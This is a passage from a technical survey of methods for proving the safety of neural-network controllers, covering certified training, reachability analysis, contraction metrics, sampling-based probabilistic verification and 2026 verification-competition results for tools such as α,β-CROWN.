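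*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied certified training to the Lyapunov condition of Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues had trained on counterexamples, which removes violations but does not tighten the bounds. Shi and colleagues think this is why verifying the lidar quadrotor took 8.9 hours.

A single bound over the whole region of states would be far too loose to train on, so they cover the region with small boxes and train on those. The loss for each box is

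max(0, G + ε) + λ·max(0, g + ε),

where G is the verifier's upper bound on the violation anywhere in the box, g is the worst violation that a gradient attack finds there, and ε is a small margin. The weight λ is only 0.0001, so the bound dominates. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box that it could not prove, along the coordinate that gives the two halves the lowest total loss. The splitting therefore concentrates on the parts of the region that still lack a proof. For the planar quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

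Training can minimize this loss trivially by shrinking the certified set to almost nothing. Shi and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that lowers V at randomly drawn states whenever too few of them lie in the certified set.

At the end of training, up to 6 percent of the boxes were still unproved. A final run of α,β-CROWN started from the training boxes instead of the whole region and split the unproved ones further. The table compares the results with those of training on counterexamples.

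| System (state variables in the proof) | Training: counterexamples | Training: bounds | Verification: counterexamples | Verification: bounds | Gain in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 8.4 min | 1.7 min | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 8.1 min | 1.5 hours | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 16 times |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar (8) | 7.5 min | 2.0 hours | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times |

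Longer training offsets some of the time saved in verification. The total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours for the planar quadrotor but fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours for the lidar version. The lidar version's proof did not finish within 12 hours without reuse of the training boxes. The larger region has 164 times the volume, but in eight dimensions that makes it only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and it still fills only about 0.1 percent of the box the team searched.

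Shi and colleagues had a clearer success with the planar aircraft, on which Yang and colleagues could not get training to work. Shi's group trained a controller for it in an hour and certified it in 16 seconds.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to certificates for systems with random disturbances. Its loss also sums bounds over a partition of the state space, and a loss of exactly zero guarantees that the certificate is valid. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) instead keeps the bounds out of training. It first trains the controller adversarially, then uses α,β-CROWN to search for the largest sublevel set it can verify. This avoids bounding millions of boxes during training, but the developer learns only after training how much of the region is provable.

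### Lengthening the proof one step at a time

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train on reachable sets and need no certificate. They add a penalty on the bounds to the loss of a standard safe reinforcement learning algorithm. Suppose a robot must stay out of the interval from a to b, and the verifier bounds its position at some step between l and h. The penalty is

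max(h − a, 0)·max(b − l, 0).

For an obstacle between 2 and 3 metres and a computed range of 1.5 to 2.4 metres, the penalty is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. It falls to zero once the range no longer overlaps the obstacle.

Their dynamics model is itself a ReLU network, so a run of k steps amounts to one deep network made of k copies of the policy and the model. Early in training, bounds over 50 steps are usually too loose to be useful. Wu and colleagues therefore use a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. They train until the bounds prove safety at the first step, or until they reach a limit on attempts, then move on to the second step, and so on. Training for a later step can undo the proof for an earlier one, so the program stores the starting regions that came close to a violation and keeps training on them.

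Bounding many steps in one pass also takes a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues instead compute a box at an intermediate step, start the next bound from that box, and send gradients only through the last stretch of steps. This loses some of the dependence between steps, but for the planar quadrotor with a 20-step horizon, it cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one starting region from 152 seconds to 20 seconds.

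Often a single policy could not be verified for every starting state. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, one policy could be verified for only 74.7 percent of the starting region. Wu and colleagues grouped the remaining states by the rule that the policy might break, fine-tuned a copy of the policy for each group, and repeated this until they had a verified policy for every starting state. The policy the robot uses then depends on where it starts.

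The final proofs covered 80 steps for a car following a lane, 50 for a car avoiding moving obstacles, 50 for the planar quadrotor with either fixed or moving obstacles, and only 15 for the 12-variable quadrotor. Policies from six other algorithms had proofs for at most 14 steps on any task. An episode lasts 500 steps, so even the longest proof covers only 16 percent of it. For the remaining steps, the evidence is that none of ten million sampled starting states led to a violation.

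### Using reachable sets as the objective

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, drop the reward and train only on the computed reachable sets. One term of their loss pulls the centre of each set towards the goal, another penalises overlap with obstacles, and a third penalises the volume of the sets. They want policies that a fast, loose verifier can check, so that a robot can check new rules while it is running.

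In one experiment, a wheeled robot had to pass two obstacles on the way to a goal. With a simple linear controller, the sampled runs avoided the obstacles but the computed sets touched one, so the proof failed. With a small neural network as the controller, the robot reached the goal in 24 steps and all the sets stayed clear of the obstacles. The method also worked for 20 steps on a simplified quadrotor with six state variables.

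Another experiment supports the claim that the looseness of a bound depends partly on how the policy was trained. Chaudhury and colleagues trained the wheeled robot twice, weighting the volume of the computed sets at 0.05 the first time and 4 the second. The two policies drove almost identically, but the second had much tighter sets. This is only one task, but it shows that a policy can become easier to verify without visibly changing its behaviour.

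They also added a penalty term for sets that move or grow near the end of the run. In one case, the computed set at step 23 lay entirely inside the set at step 22. Every state in the earlier set therefore leads back into it, so the 23-step calculation guarantees that the robot stays there indefinitely.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, built a reachability tool for this kind of training that runs entirely on a graphics processor. Like CROWN-Reach, it combines Taylor models with linear bounds. It keeps the linear terms when passing the set of reachable states to the network, whereas earlier tools of this type often reduced the set to a box first. Training lengthens the horizon gradually and reduces the starting uncertainty from a large value to its target.

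Shen and Chou trained controllers and learned dynamics models for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. The computed reachable sets became much tighter, with only a slight loss of prediction and tracking accuracy. However, penalising a dynamics model for large reachable sets could make it underestimate how fast errors spread in reality. Shen and Chou compared the sets with sampled runs of the true dynamics and found that the volumes stayed reasonably close, but the formal guarantee still covers only the learned model.

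The same tool took about 0.2 seconds to bound 100 steps of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in all. This test covered only reachability, not certified training. Long runs remain difficult. When Shen and Chou extended the horizon of the quadrotor's controller fivefold, the median computed volume was 18.6 times the sampled one, even excluding runs whose bounds had become infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2.

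### A metric in which runs converge

A Lyapunov function guarantees that a system settles at one state, but a drone following a changing path has no such state. The drone instead needs a guarantee that it will return to the path after a disturbance. A contraction metric can provide this by showing that any two nearby runs approach each other.

The metric assigns a matrix M(x) to each state x, which determines how much a small displacement in each direction counts towards distance. A region is contracting at rate c > 0 if every state in it satisfies

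MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ⪯ 0.

J contains the derivatives of the closed loop's motion with respect to the state, and Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion. The sign ⪯ 0 means the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. With one state variable and M = 1, the condition is J ≤ −c. For example, the motion dx/dt = −x + sin(t) has J = −1. Two runs that start 1 apart are 0.05 apart after three seconds, although neither ever comes to rest.

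In general, the distance between two runs shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), provided that both runs and the shortest path between them stay in the region. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, use this to follow a planned trajectory x′ with planned inputs u′. Their controller applies

u = π(x) − π(x′) + u′,

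which equals the planned input when the drone is exactly on the path.

They trained the policy and the metric together for a quadrotor with ten state variables. Bound propagation gives a range for each of the 100 entries of a 10-by-10 matrix, and the condition must hold for every matrix within these ranges. Checking each combination of extreme values would take more than 10³⁰ tests, but a known theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can run in parallel. The way the condition is written also affects whether the proof succeeds. In a one-variable example, bounding the standard expression gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't prove the condition, while bounding an algebraically equivalent expression gives −5 to 0, which is just enough to prove it.

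Training began with a region 1 percent as wide as the target and enlarged it whenever the penalty reached zero. The final region covers positions within 10 metres of the origin, speeds up to 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. A penalty of zero on this region constitutes the proof, and training reached it in 644 seconds on a desktop computer, including 62 seconds to compile the program.

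This is an impressive time for ten state variables, but the result is weaker than a proof of safety over the same region because it does not show that every run stays in the region. Harapanahalli and colleagues also leave limits on the control inputs to future work. They give a simple sufficient condition for following a path, which with their settings is that the drone's starting distance from the planned state is less than about a seventh of the path's distance from the region's edge. The limit on roll and pitch is 0.39 radians, so the condition covers starting states within about 0.056 of the planned one. If only the position differs, this is less than 6 centimetres, in a region 20 metres wide. A more exact calculation with the metric might cover more starting states, but finding the shortest paths is hard. In simulation, the drone converged from much farther away, and some runs left the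 region and came back.

### What a provable policy costs

Wu and colleagues give the most useful comparison of rewards. For each task, the table compares their policy with the highest-reward policy from the six other algorithms. The last column gives the share of sampled starting states from which that other policy stayed safe for the whole episode. Wu and colleagues' policies stayed safe from all sampled starting states on every task.

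| Task | Reward with proof | Highest reward of the other algorithms | Safe episodes of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 214 ± 5 | 383 ± 7 | 99.9% |
| Avoiding moving vehicles | 401 ± 4 | 393 ± 35 | 89.5% |
| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 401 ± 20 | 411 ± 25 | 97.5% |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 364 ± 4 | 374 ± 6 | 99.3% |
| 12-variable quadrotor | 122 ± 14 | 145 ± 12 | 88.3% |

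Defenders of certified training can point out that it loses little reward on most tasks and that the competing policies earned some of their reward while breaking the safety rules. This argument is good for the 12-variable quadrotor, where the higher-reward policy was unsafe from more than a tenth of the starting states. It is weaker for lane following, where the competing policy already had a proof over 80 steps for 99.8 percent of the starting region and failed from fewer than one in a thousand sampled starts. Extending the proof to the rest of the region coincided with a 44 percent loss of reward. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be.

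The rewards are averages over only ten episodes, and none of these tasks, such as controlling a pendulum or a hovering drone, requires a large policy. Shi and colleagues used controllers with eight units per layer, and Harapanahalli and colleagues used two layers of 32. The results therefore give little indication of how much performance a policy that needs thousands of units would lose by being made verifiable.

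Penalising wide bounds also favours smooth policies, whose actions change little when the state changes a little. Such policies are often more robust, but they may perform worse when the task calls for an abrupt choice, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Training separate policies for different starting states, as Wu and colleagues do, avoids part of this problem because the robot makes one such choice before it sets off.

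Certified training is least useful to a tester who has to judge a finished policy, because fine-tuning that policy until a proof succeeds produces a different one. Defenders of the method can reply that most developers are free to retrain, and that deploying a controller nobody can check makes little sense when a checkable one performs almost as well.

A tester who cannot replace the policy could train a copy of it whose properties can be proved. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) use networks whose activation functions are polynomials in a form that makes their range easy to bound. They trained one to imitate part of a small language model and built another from a linear approximation of a simulated running robot and its controller. For both, they computed guaranteed bounds on the set of inputs that lead to a given outcome. The guarantees cover only the substitute networks, and Albool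 and Shoukry relied on experiments to relate these networks to the original systems.

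## Proving what can be proved and sampling the rest

Other methods use random samples to close gaps such as the one between Albool and Shoukry's substitute networks and the original systems. They produce probabilistic statements, such as 99.9 percent confidence that at least 99.5 percent of a region is safe. Supporters consider such a statement the right target when an exact proof takes too much computing. These methods suit a tester judging a finished policy because they don't change the policy. The number of samples needed for a single region depends only on the two percentages, not on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

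These methods still use a verifier's bounds or a reachable set where they can. The main difficulty is tracking which conclusions hold for every input and which hold only for a randomly drawn input.

### Measuring how much of a region fails

A counterexample does not show how much of a region fails, which was the problem with the 752 colliding Turtlebot policies. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) therefore ask for the violation rate, the share of inputs in the region that break the property. Marchesini and colleagues subtracted the same quantity from the reward during training.

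Suppose the toy policy u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) must output at least 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. It fails for x below −0.5, so the violation rate is 25 percent. An exact counter can compute this rate by running two ordinary verification queries on each piece of the region, one for an input that breaks the rule and one for an input that satisfies it. If both exist, the counter halves the piece. It first cuts at 0 and finds no violation on the right. It then cuts the left half at −0.5, which separates the unsafe inputs from the safe ones.

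Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. #P is the counting version of NP, the class of problems that count solutions when each solution is easy to check. The proof builds on Katz and colleagues' method for turning 3-SAT problems into networks. Each violating input of such a network corresponds to exactly one solution of the 3-SAT problem, so a fast program for counting violations would also count the solutions of any 3-SAT problem, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Counting is also at least as hard as deciding whether there are any violations, because a violation exists whenever the count is above zero.

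In practice, exact counting is slow even on small networks. On networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, the exact counter took more than three hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five or ten inputs.

An approximate rate is much easier to obtain. CountingProVe, a randomised method from the same study, repeatedly cuts the region in two and keeps one side at random. When the remaining piece is small enough, it counts the violations there exactly, then scales up the count. For one of the aircraft networks, it took about four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45 and 5.01 percent, with at least 99 percent confidence. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, later ran a million random inputs through the same network and got a rate of 0.75 percent in 0.6 seconds. The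 statistical error of that estimate is about 0.02 percentage points at the same level of confidence.

Plain sampling is therefore hard to beat if the tester only wants the failure rate. But it does not show where the failures are, and a shield or a retraining program requires that information.

### How many clean samples are enough

To map the failures, a program has to decide whether a given box is safe. Suppose it draws n random inputs from the box and all of them obey the property. If more than 0.5 percent of the box were unsafe, each draw would be safe with a probability below 0.995, and all n draws with a probability below 0.995ⁿ. To push this below 0.001, the program needs

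n ≥ ln 0.001 / ln 0.995 = 6.9078 / 0.0050125 ≈ 1,378.1,

so 1,379 clean samples are enough. In general, n = ln δ / ln R, where R is the share of the box that should be safe and δ is the accepted risk of error. The formula follows from a 1942 result by the statistician S. S. Wilks and assumes nothing about the network.

The 99.9 percent is the reliability of the test, meaning that a box more than 0.5 percent unsafe passes at most one time in a thousand. Reducing that risk to one in a million requires few extra samples, 2,757 in total. Lowering the permitted unsafe share requires many more. With the risk kept at one in a thousand, it takes 6,905 samples to show that a box is at least 99.9 percent safe, and about 6.9 million to show that it is at least 99.9999 percent safe.

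### Splitting with sampled bounds

ε-ProVe, the program that Marzari and colleagues built on this formula, works like branch and bound with sampled bounds in place of proven ones. It first adds a layer to the network so that a single output is positive when the property holds and negative when it fails. It then samples a box and records the lowest and highest output. If the lowest is at least zero, the box counts as safe, and if the highest is below zero, it counts as unsafe. Otherwise, the program halves the box and samples each half. Boxes that are still mixed at a chosen minimum size stay out of the safe set.

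A sampled range is never wider than the true range, so the program avoids the looseness that made proofs fail in earlier examples. But unlike a range from bound propagation, it can be too narrow, so a box with a small unsafe corner can pass.

The risk of error adds up over many boxes. With 1,379 samples each, 10,000 bad boxes would produce up to ten false passes on average. For 99.9 percent confidence in all of them together, the risk per box must fall to one in ten million, which requires 3,216 samples per box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. With ten times as many boxes, each would need only about 460 more samples.

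The theorem counts the boxes that the program returns, but a bad box could pass by chance each time one is tested, so it is safer to count every box tested. The experiments allowed up to 18 successive cuts, which could produce about 524,000 boxes, and each box would require about 4,000 samples. The shortfall is small and easy to correct.

Tests of ε-ProVe used navigation policies with 22 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and five possible actions. For one policy, ε-ProVe returned 545 safe boxes in about a minute, covering 64.7 percent of the region. The true safe share, estimated from a million random inputs, was 67.6 percent. For another policy, ε-ProVe rated the whole region safe in 0.4 seconds, and a conventional verifier confirmed the result.

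### Fewer boxes, or proven ones

Repeated halving can break a region into thousands of small boxes, which are awkward to inspect and can fill the computer's memory. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, address this with RF-ProVe. The preimage in the title is the set of inputs that lead to a given kind of output, such as one particular action. RF-ProVe approximates this set in four steps:

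1. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and labels each one as inside or outside the preimage.
2. It trains shallow decision trees on the labels. Each tree cuts the region into at most 32 boxes.
3. It keeps the boxes whose examples all lie inside the preimage and tests them with 1,379 fresh inputs each. A single failure rules a box out.
4. It adds boxes from further trees until they cover a target share of the preimage, as estimated from a separate random sample.

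The third step matters because a box with few examples may look clean when it isn't. When Marzari and colleagues left this step out on the Lunar Lander task, the share of wrong inputs in the returned boxes rose from 0.3 to 3.5 percent, and the number of boxes rose from 42 to 190.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses samples as a guide but proves every piece it returns. It starts from the linear bounds of tools such as α,β-CROWN. For the toy policy, the linear lower bound was u ≥ (x + 1)/2, which is at least 0.5 when x ≥ 0, so every input in [0, 1] gives an output of at least 0.5. This inner set covers two thirds of the true set, [−0.5, 1]. The upper bound u ≤ x + 1 shows that every input below −0.5 fails. After one cut at 0, the bounds are exact on both sides, and the proven pieces together cover all of [−0.5, 1].

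With several inputs and conditions, each piece is a polytope, a flat-sided region where all the linear lower bounds are at least zero. PREMAP uses random samples to estimate which box has the largest gap between the part proven to meet the conditions and the part that actually meets them, and splits that box next. It also tunes the slopes of the linear bounds to maximize the proven volume, whereas an ordinary verifier tunes them to raise the lower bound on the lowest output. A poor sample can waste a split or distort the estimate of how much the polytopes cover, but it cannot make a polytope include an input that violates the conditions.

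In the first test, the network took two inputs giving a position in a square with four parking lots and classified the position by lot. Exact enumeration took over 50 minutes for each lot. PREMAP's proven pieces covered 92 to 96 percent of the preimage after about one second.

### What giving up the proof saves

In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare the methods using figures from the RF-ProVe study. The table gives the share of the preimage covered, the number of pieces and the time. The target coverage was 90 percent for the two aircraft tasks and 75 percent for the other two.

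| Task | PREMAP (all pieces proven) | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (VCAS) | 90.8%, 15 pieces, 12.8 s | 90.5%, 122 pieces, 0.65 s | 90.5%, 15 pieces, 0.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 75.5%, 66 pieces, 32 s | 76.5%, 72 pieces, 2 s | 76.8%, 22 pieces, 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 75.1%, 97 pieces, 85 s | 76.5%, 440 pieces, 12 s | 75.6%, 42 pieces, 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | 78.7%, 1,002 pieces, 656 s | 85.0%, 4,929 pieces, 260 s | 90.1%, 136 pieces, 66 s |

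On VCAS, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which still proves its result, covered 90.5 percent of the preimage in 12.8 seconds without any errors. RF-ProVe, which uses sampling, reached the same coverage in 0.3 seconds, but 0.06 percent of what it returned was wrong. Most of the time saved therefore came from leaving out about a tenth of the preimage, which made the calculation roughly 500 times faster. Replacing proof with sampling made it another 40 times faster.

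The case for sampling is stronger on Dubin's rejoin, a task in which one aircraft joins another in formation. PREMAP ran for 656 seconds without reaching the target, and ε-ProVe ran into memory problems. RF-ProVe reached the target in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3 percent. In a separate test on synthetic data with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe's coverage stayed above 75 percent and its error below 5 percent.

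These measured errors are more convincing than RF-ProVe's theorem. The program tests each box with 1,379 samples however many boxes there are, so the 99.9 percent confidence applies to each box separately. A box that already contains 1,379 training examples skips the fresh test, even though its borders were fitted to those same examples when the tree was trained. The proof also adds up the boxes' volumes as if they never overlapped, but they can. Testing the finished map as a whole would be a simple remedy. If 60 of 20,000 fresh random inputs from the map were wrong, the tester could say with 99.9 percent confidence that the map's error is below 0.5 percent, regardless of how the program found the boxes.

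The theorem also guarantees a minimum coverage, but only with enough training examples. For trees with five levels of cuts, it requires more than 1,379 × 32ᴺ examples, where N is the number of inputs. Cart-pole has four inputs, so it would need about 1.4 billion examples, but RF-ProVe used 20,000. The coverage figures in the table therefore depend on the separate random sample, which is a sound way to estimate them.

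These percentages are all shares of volume. They are a poor guide to how often a robot meets the unsafe inputs, because a policy can steer the robot towards them. A box can meet the target of 99.5 percent even if every run of the robot ends up in the other 0.5 percent.

A verifier can also use samples to calculate the bounds themselves. PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method from Marzari and colleagues, combines linear bounds with probabilistic reasoning to bound the probability that a policy picks an unsafe action somewhere in a region of uncertain inputs. Unlike some earlier probabilistic verifiers, which required restrictive assumptions about the noise in those inputs, it does not assume a particular noise model.

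### Copying a camera controller

The methods above judge single decisions, but Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, combine proof and sampling to judge whole runs of controllers that read camera images. They used reinforcement learning to train convolutional networks to control a pendulum, a mountain car and a cart-pole. The pendulum network receives a 64-by-64 image and the pendulum's speed of rotation. A reachability tool cannot handle this directly, because it would need a practical description of how thousands of pixels change from one step to the next.

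Geng and colleagues therefore verify a small copy of the controller and measure how far it departs from the original:

1. They train a network with two layers of 20 units to imitate the image controller. The copy reads the true state, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, so it needs no image.
2. POLAR bounds every state that the system can reach under the copy.
3. They run both controllers from the same random starting states and record the largest distance between the two runs at any step.
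4. They widen the reachable set by a statistical bound on this distance. If the widened set at the final step lies inside the goal, they label the starting states safe.

Distillation trains a small network on the outputs of a larger one. Here the small network is trained to match the larger one's actions and to keep its own Lipschitz constant low, since POLAR's bounds are tighter for a function that is not steep. If these aims conflict, the program prioritizes matching the actions and adjusts the weights in a direction that does not make the network steeper. Where a small network is still inaccurate, Geng and colleagues divide the starting states and train a separate one for each part.

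The method requires a dynamics model for POLAR and a set of images labelled with the true state, which a laboratory with extra sensors could provide. It does not require a formula for how the camera produces an image.

The bound in the fourth step comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. Geng and colleagues used 60 random starts in each region of starting states. If we add one more random start and sort all 61 errors, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 61 places, because all the starts come from the same distribution. The new error is therefore no larger than the 58th smallest of the 60 recorded errors with a probability of at least 58/61, or 95.1 percent. The 57th smallest would give only 93.4 percent, so a failure rate of at most 5 percent requires the 58th. This argument holds for any distribution of errors and any pair of controllers.

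### How much the combination certifies

Geng and colleagues divided the starting states of each task into small cells (40,000 for the pendulum, for example) and verified each cell separately, which took about six hours per task. To judge the results, they simulated ten runs of the image controller from each cell and called the cell truly safe if all ten ended in the goal. They also tried conformal prediction alone, without a copy or a reachable set, on the same runs.

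| Task | Truly safe cells certified by sampling alone | Truly safe cells certified by copies and sampling | Certified cells with a failing run, sampling alone | Certified cells with a failing run, copies and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 79% | 0.02% | 0.15% |
| Mountain car | 47% | 72% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Cart-pole | 67% | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The combination certified more of the safe cells on every task, probably because POLAR examines each cell separately, whereas a statistical bound applies to a region containing hundreds of cells. However, the combination made more mistakes on the pendulum and the mountain car. About 100 of the certified mountain car cells had at least one failing run.

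On the pendulum, using four copies instead of one raised the share of safe cells certified from 47 to 79 percent. On the mountain car, ten copies did no better than one. Geng and colleagues also tried bounding the difference between the two controllers' actions and widening the range of actions at every step. This certified only 41 percent of the safe cells for the pendulum, 27 percent for the mountain car and 72 percent for the cart-pole.

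One test added random noise to the state before producing each image, to see how well the method works when states and images match less exactly. On the pendulum, the share of safe cells that the first version certified fell to 67 percent with a small amount of noise and to 53 percent with ten times as much. No certified cell had a failing run in either case.

For the pendulum, the statistical bounds required 3,840 sampled runs, plus those used to train the copies. The test that determined which cells were truly safe used 400,000 runs. If simulation is fast, a tester might just run the larger test, so the method is more attractive when each run of the image controller takes a long time.

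### One random run and all runs

Conformal prediction guarantees only that one new run, started from a state drawn at random from the region, stays within the bound with a probability of at least 95 percent. Geng and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their first theorem, that with a probability of at least 95 percent the widened set contains every state the image controller can reach from the region. In their appendix, they prove the bound for a random start, then wrongly assert, without argument, that the same confidence carries over to the set of all runs.

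Suppose, for example, that the copy matches the image controller exactly from 99 percent of the starting states, but from the other 1 percent the image controller takes the system far outside the copy's reachable set. The 58th smallest of 60 errors is zero unless at least three of the samples come from the bad 1 percent, which happens only about 2 percent of the time. In the other 98 percent of attempts, the tester does not widen the set, so it misses the bad runs, even though the theorem says the set should miss any run in at most 5 percent of attempts. The conformal bound remains correct, because the next random run stays inside the set with 99 percent probability.

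The claim also fails when Geng and colleagues combine regions. The pendulum has 64 regions, each with its own bound. If each bound held independently with 95 percent probability, all 64 would hold with a probability of only 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 percent. Yet their theorem for the whole set of starting states keeps the 95 percent figure. For all 64 bounds to hold with 95 percent probability, each would need a probability of about 99.92 percent, which requires about 1,250 samples per region instead of 60.

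The 95 percent applies to a region as a whole, not to each certified cell in it. A pendulum region contains 625 cells, and the starts that exceed the bound could completely fill 31 of them. Every run from those cells would then break the bound, even though the region met its target. The low error rates in the experiments suggest that this was uncommon on these three tasks, but the theorem does not rule it out.

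Even for a single random run, the 95 percent is an average over all the sets of 60 samples the tester might have drawn. If errors vary continuously, a particular bound has a 42 percent chance of covering less than 95 percent of starts and a 5 percent chance of covering less than 90 percent. With 64 regions, about three of the bounds would cover less than 90 percent.

If a tester draws 1,379 random starts from a region and takes the largest error as the bound, then by the formula behind ε-ProVe, with 99.9 percent confidence, at least 99.5 percent of the starts in that region have errors within that bound. Combined with POLAR's reachable set, this gives the same guarantee for the image controller's runs, although the remaining 0.5 percent may behave in any way.

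Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification. They suggest that a solver might one day prove a bound on the difference between the two controllers. That bound would cover every starting state, but the solver would have to analyse the image network, which the copy was meant to make unnecessary.

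## Does the number of state variables or the size of the network set the limit?

Solvers cannot analyse a full-size image controller directly, so researchers verify a small copy of it instead. Nearly every proof described so far used a smaller network, a narrower region or a shorter run than the real task would require. Some researchers expect better verifiers to make these reductions unnecessary, while others think the computation grows too fast for any verifier to handle the full task.

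A verification problem can be large in four ways. The network can have many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or many inputs, and the proof can cover a large part of the possible inputs or many time steps.

### Networks with 138 million parameters and with 275

The 2026 verification contest ranked 13 tools and covered a wide range of sizes. The table shows six of its benchmarks, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. The last column leaves out SobolBox, which estimates bounds from samples and so cannot prove anything.

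| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region in each query | Time limit per query | Tools that decided every query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNET16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to the pixels of one image | 20 min | 1 |
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | the whole input square | 10 min | 4 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | part of the input range | 116 s | 3 |
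| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | the whole unit cube | 100 s | 4 |
| cersyve (safety certificates) | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | the whole state space | about 90 s | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU (Lyapunov function) | 275 | 6 | a ring around the equilibrium | under 30 s | 2 |

The number of parameters clearly does not explain the difference in results between the VGGNET16 and LSNC-ReLU benchmarks. The VGGNET16 network has about 500,000 times as many parameters, yet four tools proved at least 15 of its 18 properties, while only two tools proved anything about the LSNC-ReLU network.

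The size of the region explains much of the difference. A VGGNET16 query starts from one photograph and allows changes to its pixels, sometimes to a single pixel and sometimes to all 150,528 values. If the changes are small, the input of most ReLUs stays on one side of zero, so the network is almost linear within the region and bound propagation loses little precision. A query about a whole state space leaves many more ReLUs undecided. TLLVerifyBench also suggests that parameter count alone does not set the limit. Its networks have up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero, and its queries cover the entire input range, but a verifier has only two inputs to split.

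Another benchmark, Relusplitter, tests the effect of undecided ReLUs more directly. It uses a program that rewrites a network to have more undecided ReLUs while computing the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and a new tool, vibecheck, decided all 120 queries in this benchmark, but several other tools failed to decide a third or more.

Network size still matters for borderline queries. In tests with a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN timed out on 6.6 percent of queries about one image classifier and 14.3 percent of queries about a wider version of it. When the researchers trained both versions to withstand input changes four times as large and tested them at that size, 1.3 percent of queries timed out for each. How a network was trained can therefore matter more than its width.

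The SAT ReLU results suggest that the number of inputs alone does not set the limit. These networks encode random 3-SAT problems, using a construction similar to the one Katz and colleagues used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Halving the range of each of 100 inputs would give about 10³⁰ boxes, but four tools decided all 100 queries within 100 seconds each. A verifier can split on ReLUs instead of inputs, and a random 3-SAT problem of this size is usually far easier than the worst case.

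None of these benchmarks follows a policy through a long run. A long run can make a proof fail even with few state variables, as the cart-pole benchmark showed with its 500 decisions. A certificate avoids following the run, but its proof has to cover every state in a large region.

### Results on whole state spaces

The cersyve benchmark requires a proof of this kind. Each network combines a learned safety certificate with the policy, the dynamics and the constraints for a control task with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that every state the certificate rates as safe satisfies the constraints and leads only to states also rated as safe. Half of the 12 properties are true and half are false.

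LSNC-ReLU uses a Lyapunov function V for the planar quadrotor, trained with the method of Shi and colleagues. A small ReLU network approximates the quadrotor's equations of motion, so any proof applies to that approximation. Each query covers a random ring of states where V lies between two values. Of the 80 properties, 68 are true.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives results for the aircraft and cersyve benchmarks a year earlier. The table counts only correct answers, and a dash means the tool had none or did not take part.

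| Tool | ACAS Xu 2025 (of 186) | ACAS Xu 2026 (of 186) | cersyve 2025 (of 12) | cersyve 2026 (of 12) | LSNC-ReLU 2026 (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 186 | 12 | 12 | 80 |
| vibecheck | – | 186 | – | 12 | 80 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 186 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 183 | 10 | 12 | – |
| CORA | 183 | 184 | 11 | 11 | – |
| nnenum | 186 | 183 | – | 3 | – |
| Bright | – | 179 | – | – | – |
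| ACT | – | 178 | – | 9 | – |
| NNV | 110 | 177 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| SobolBox | 161 | 157 | 6 | 6 | – |
| n2v | – | 118 | – | 6 | – |
| SuperSimple | – | 92 | – | 6 | – |
| Agate | – | 85 | – | – | – |

Counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs on these benchmarks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then bound propagation without splitting, found all six violations in cersyve but proved none of the six true properties. PyRAT and NNV found most of the violations in LSNC-ReLU but proved none of its true properties. LSNC-ReLU may favour α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, but vibecheck matched α,β-CROWN's result.

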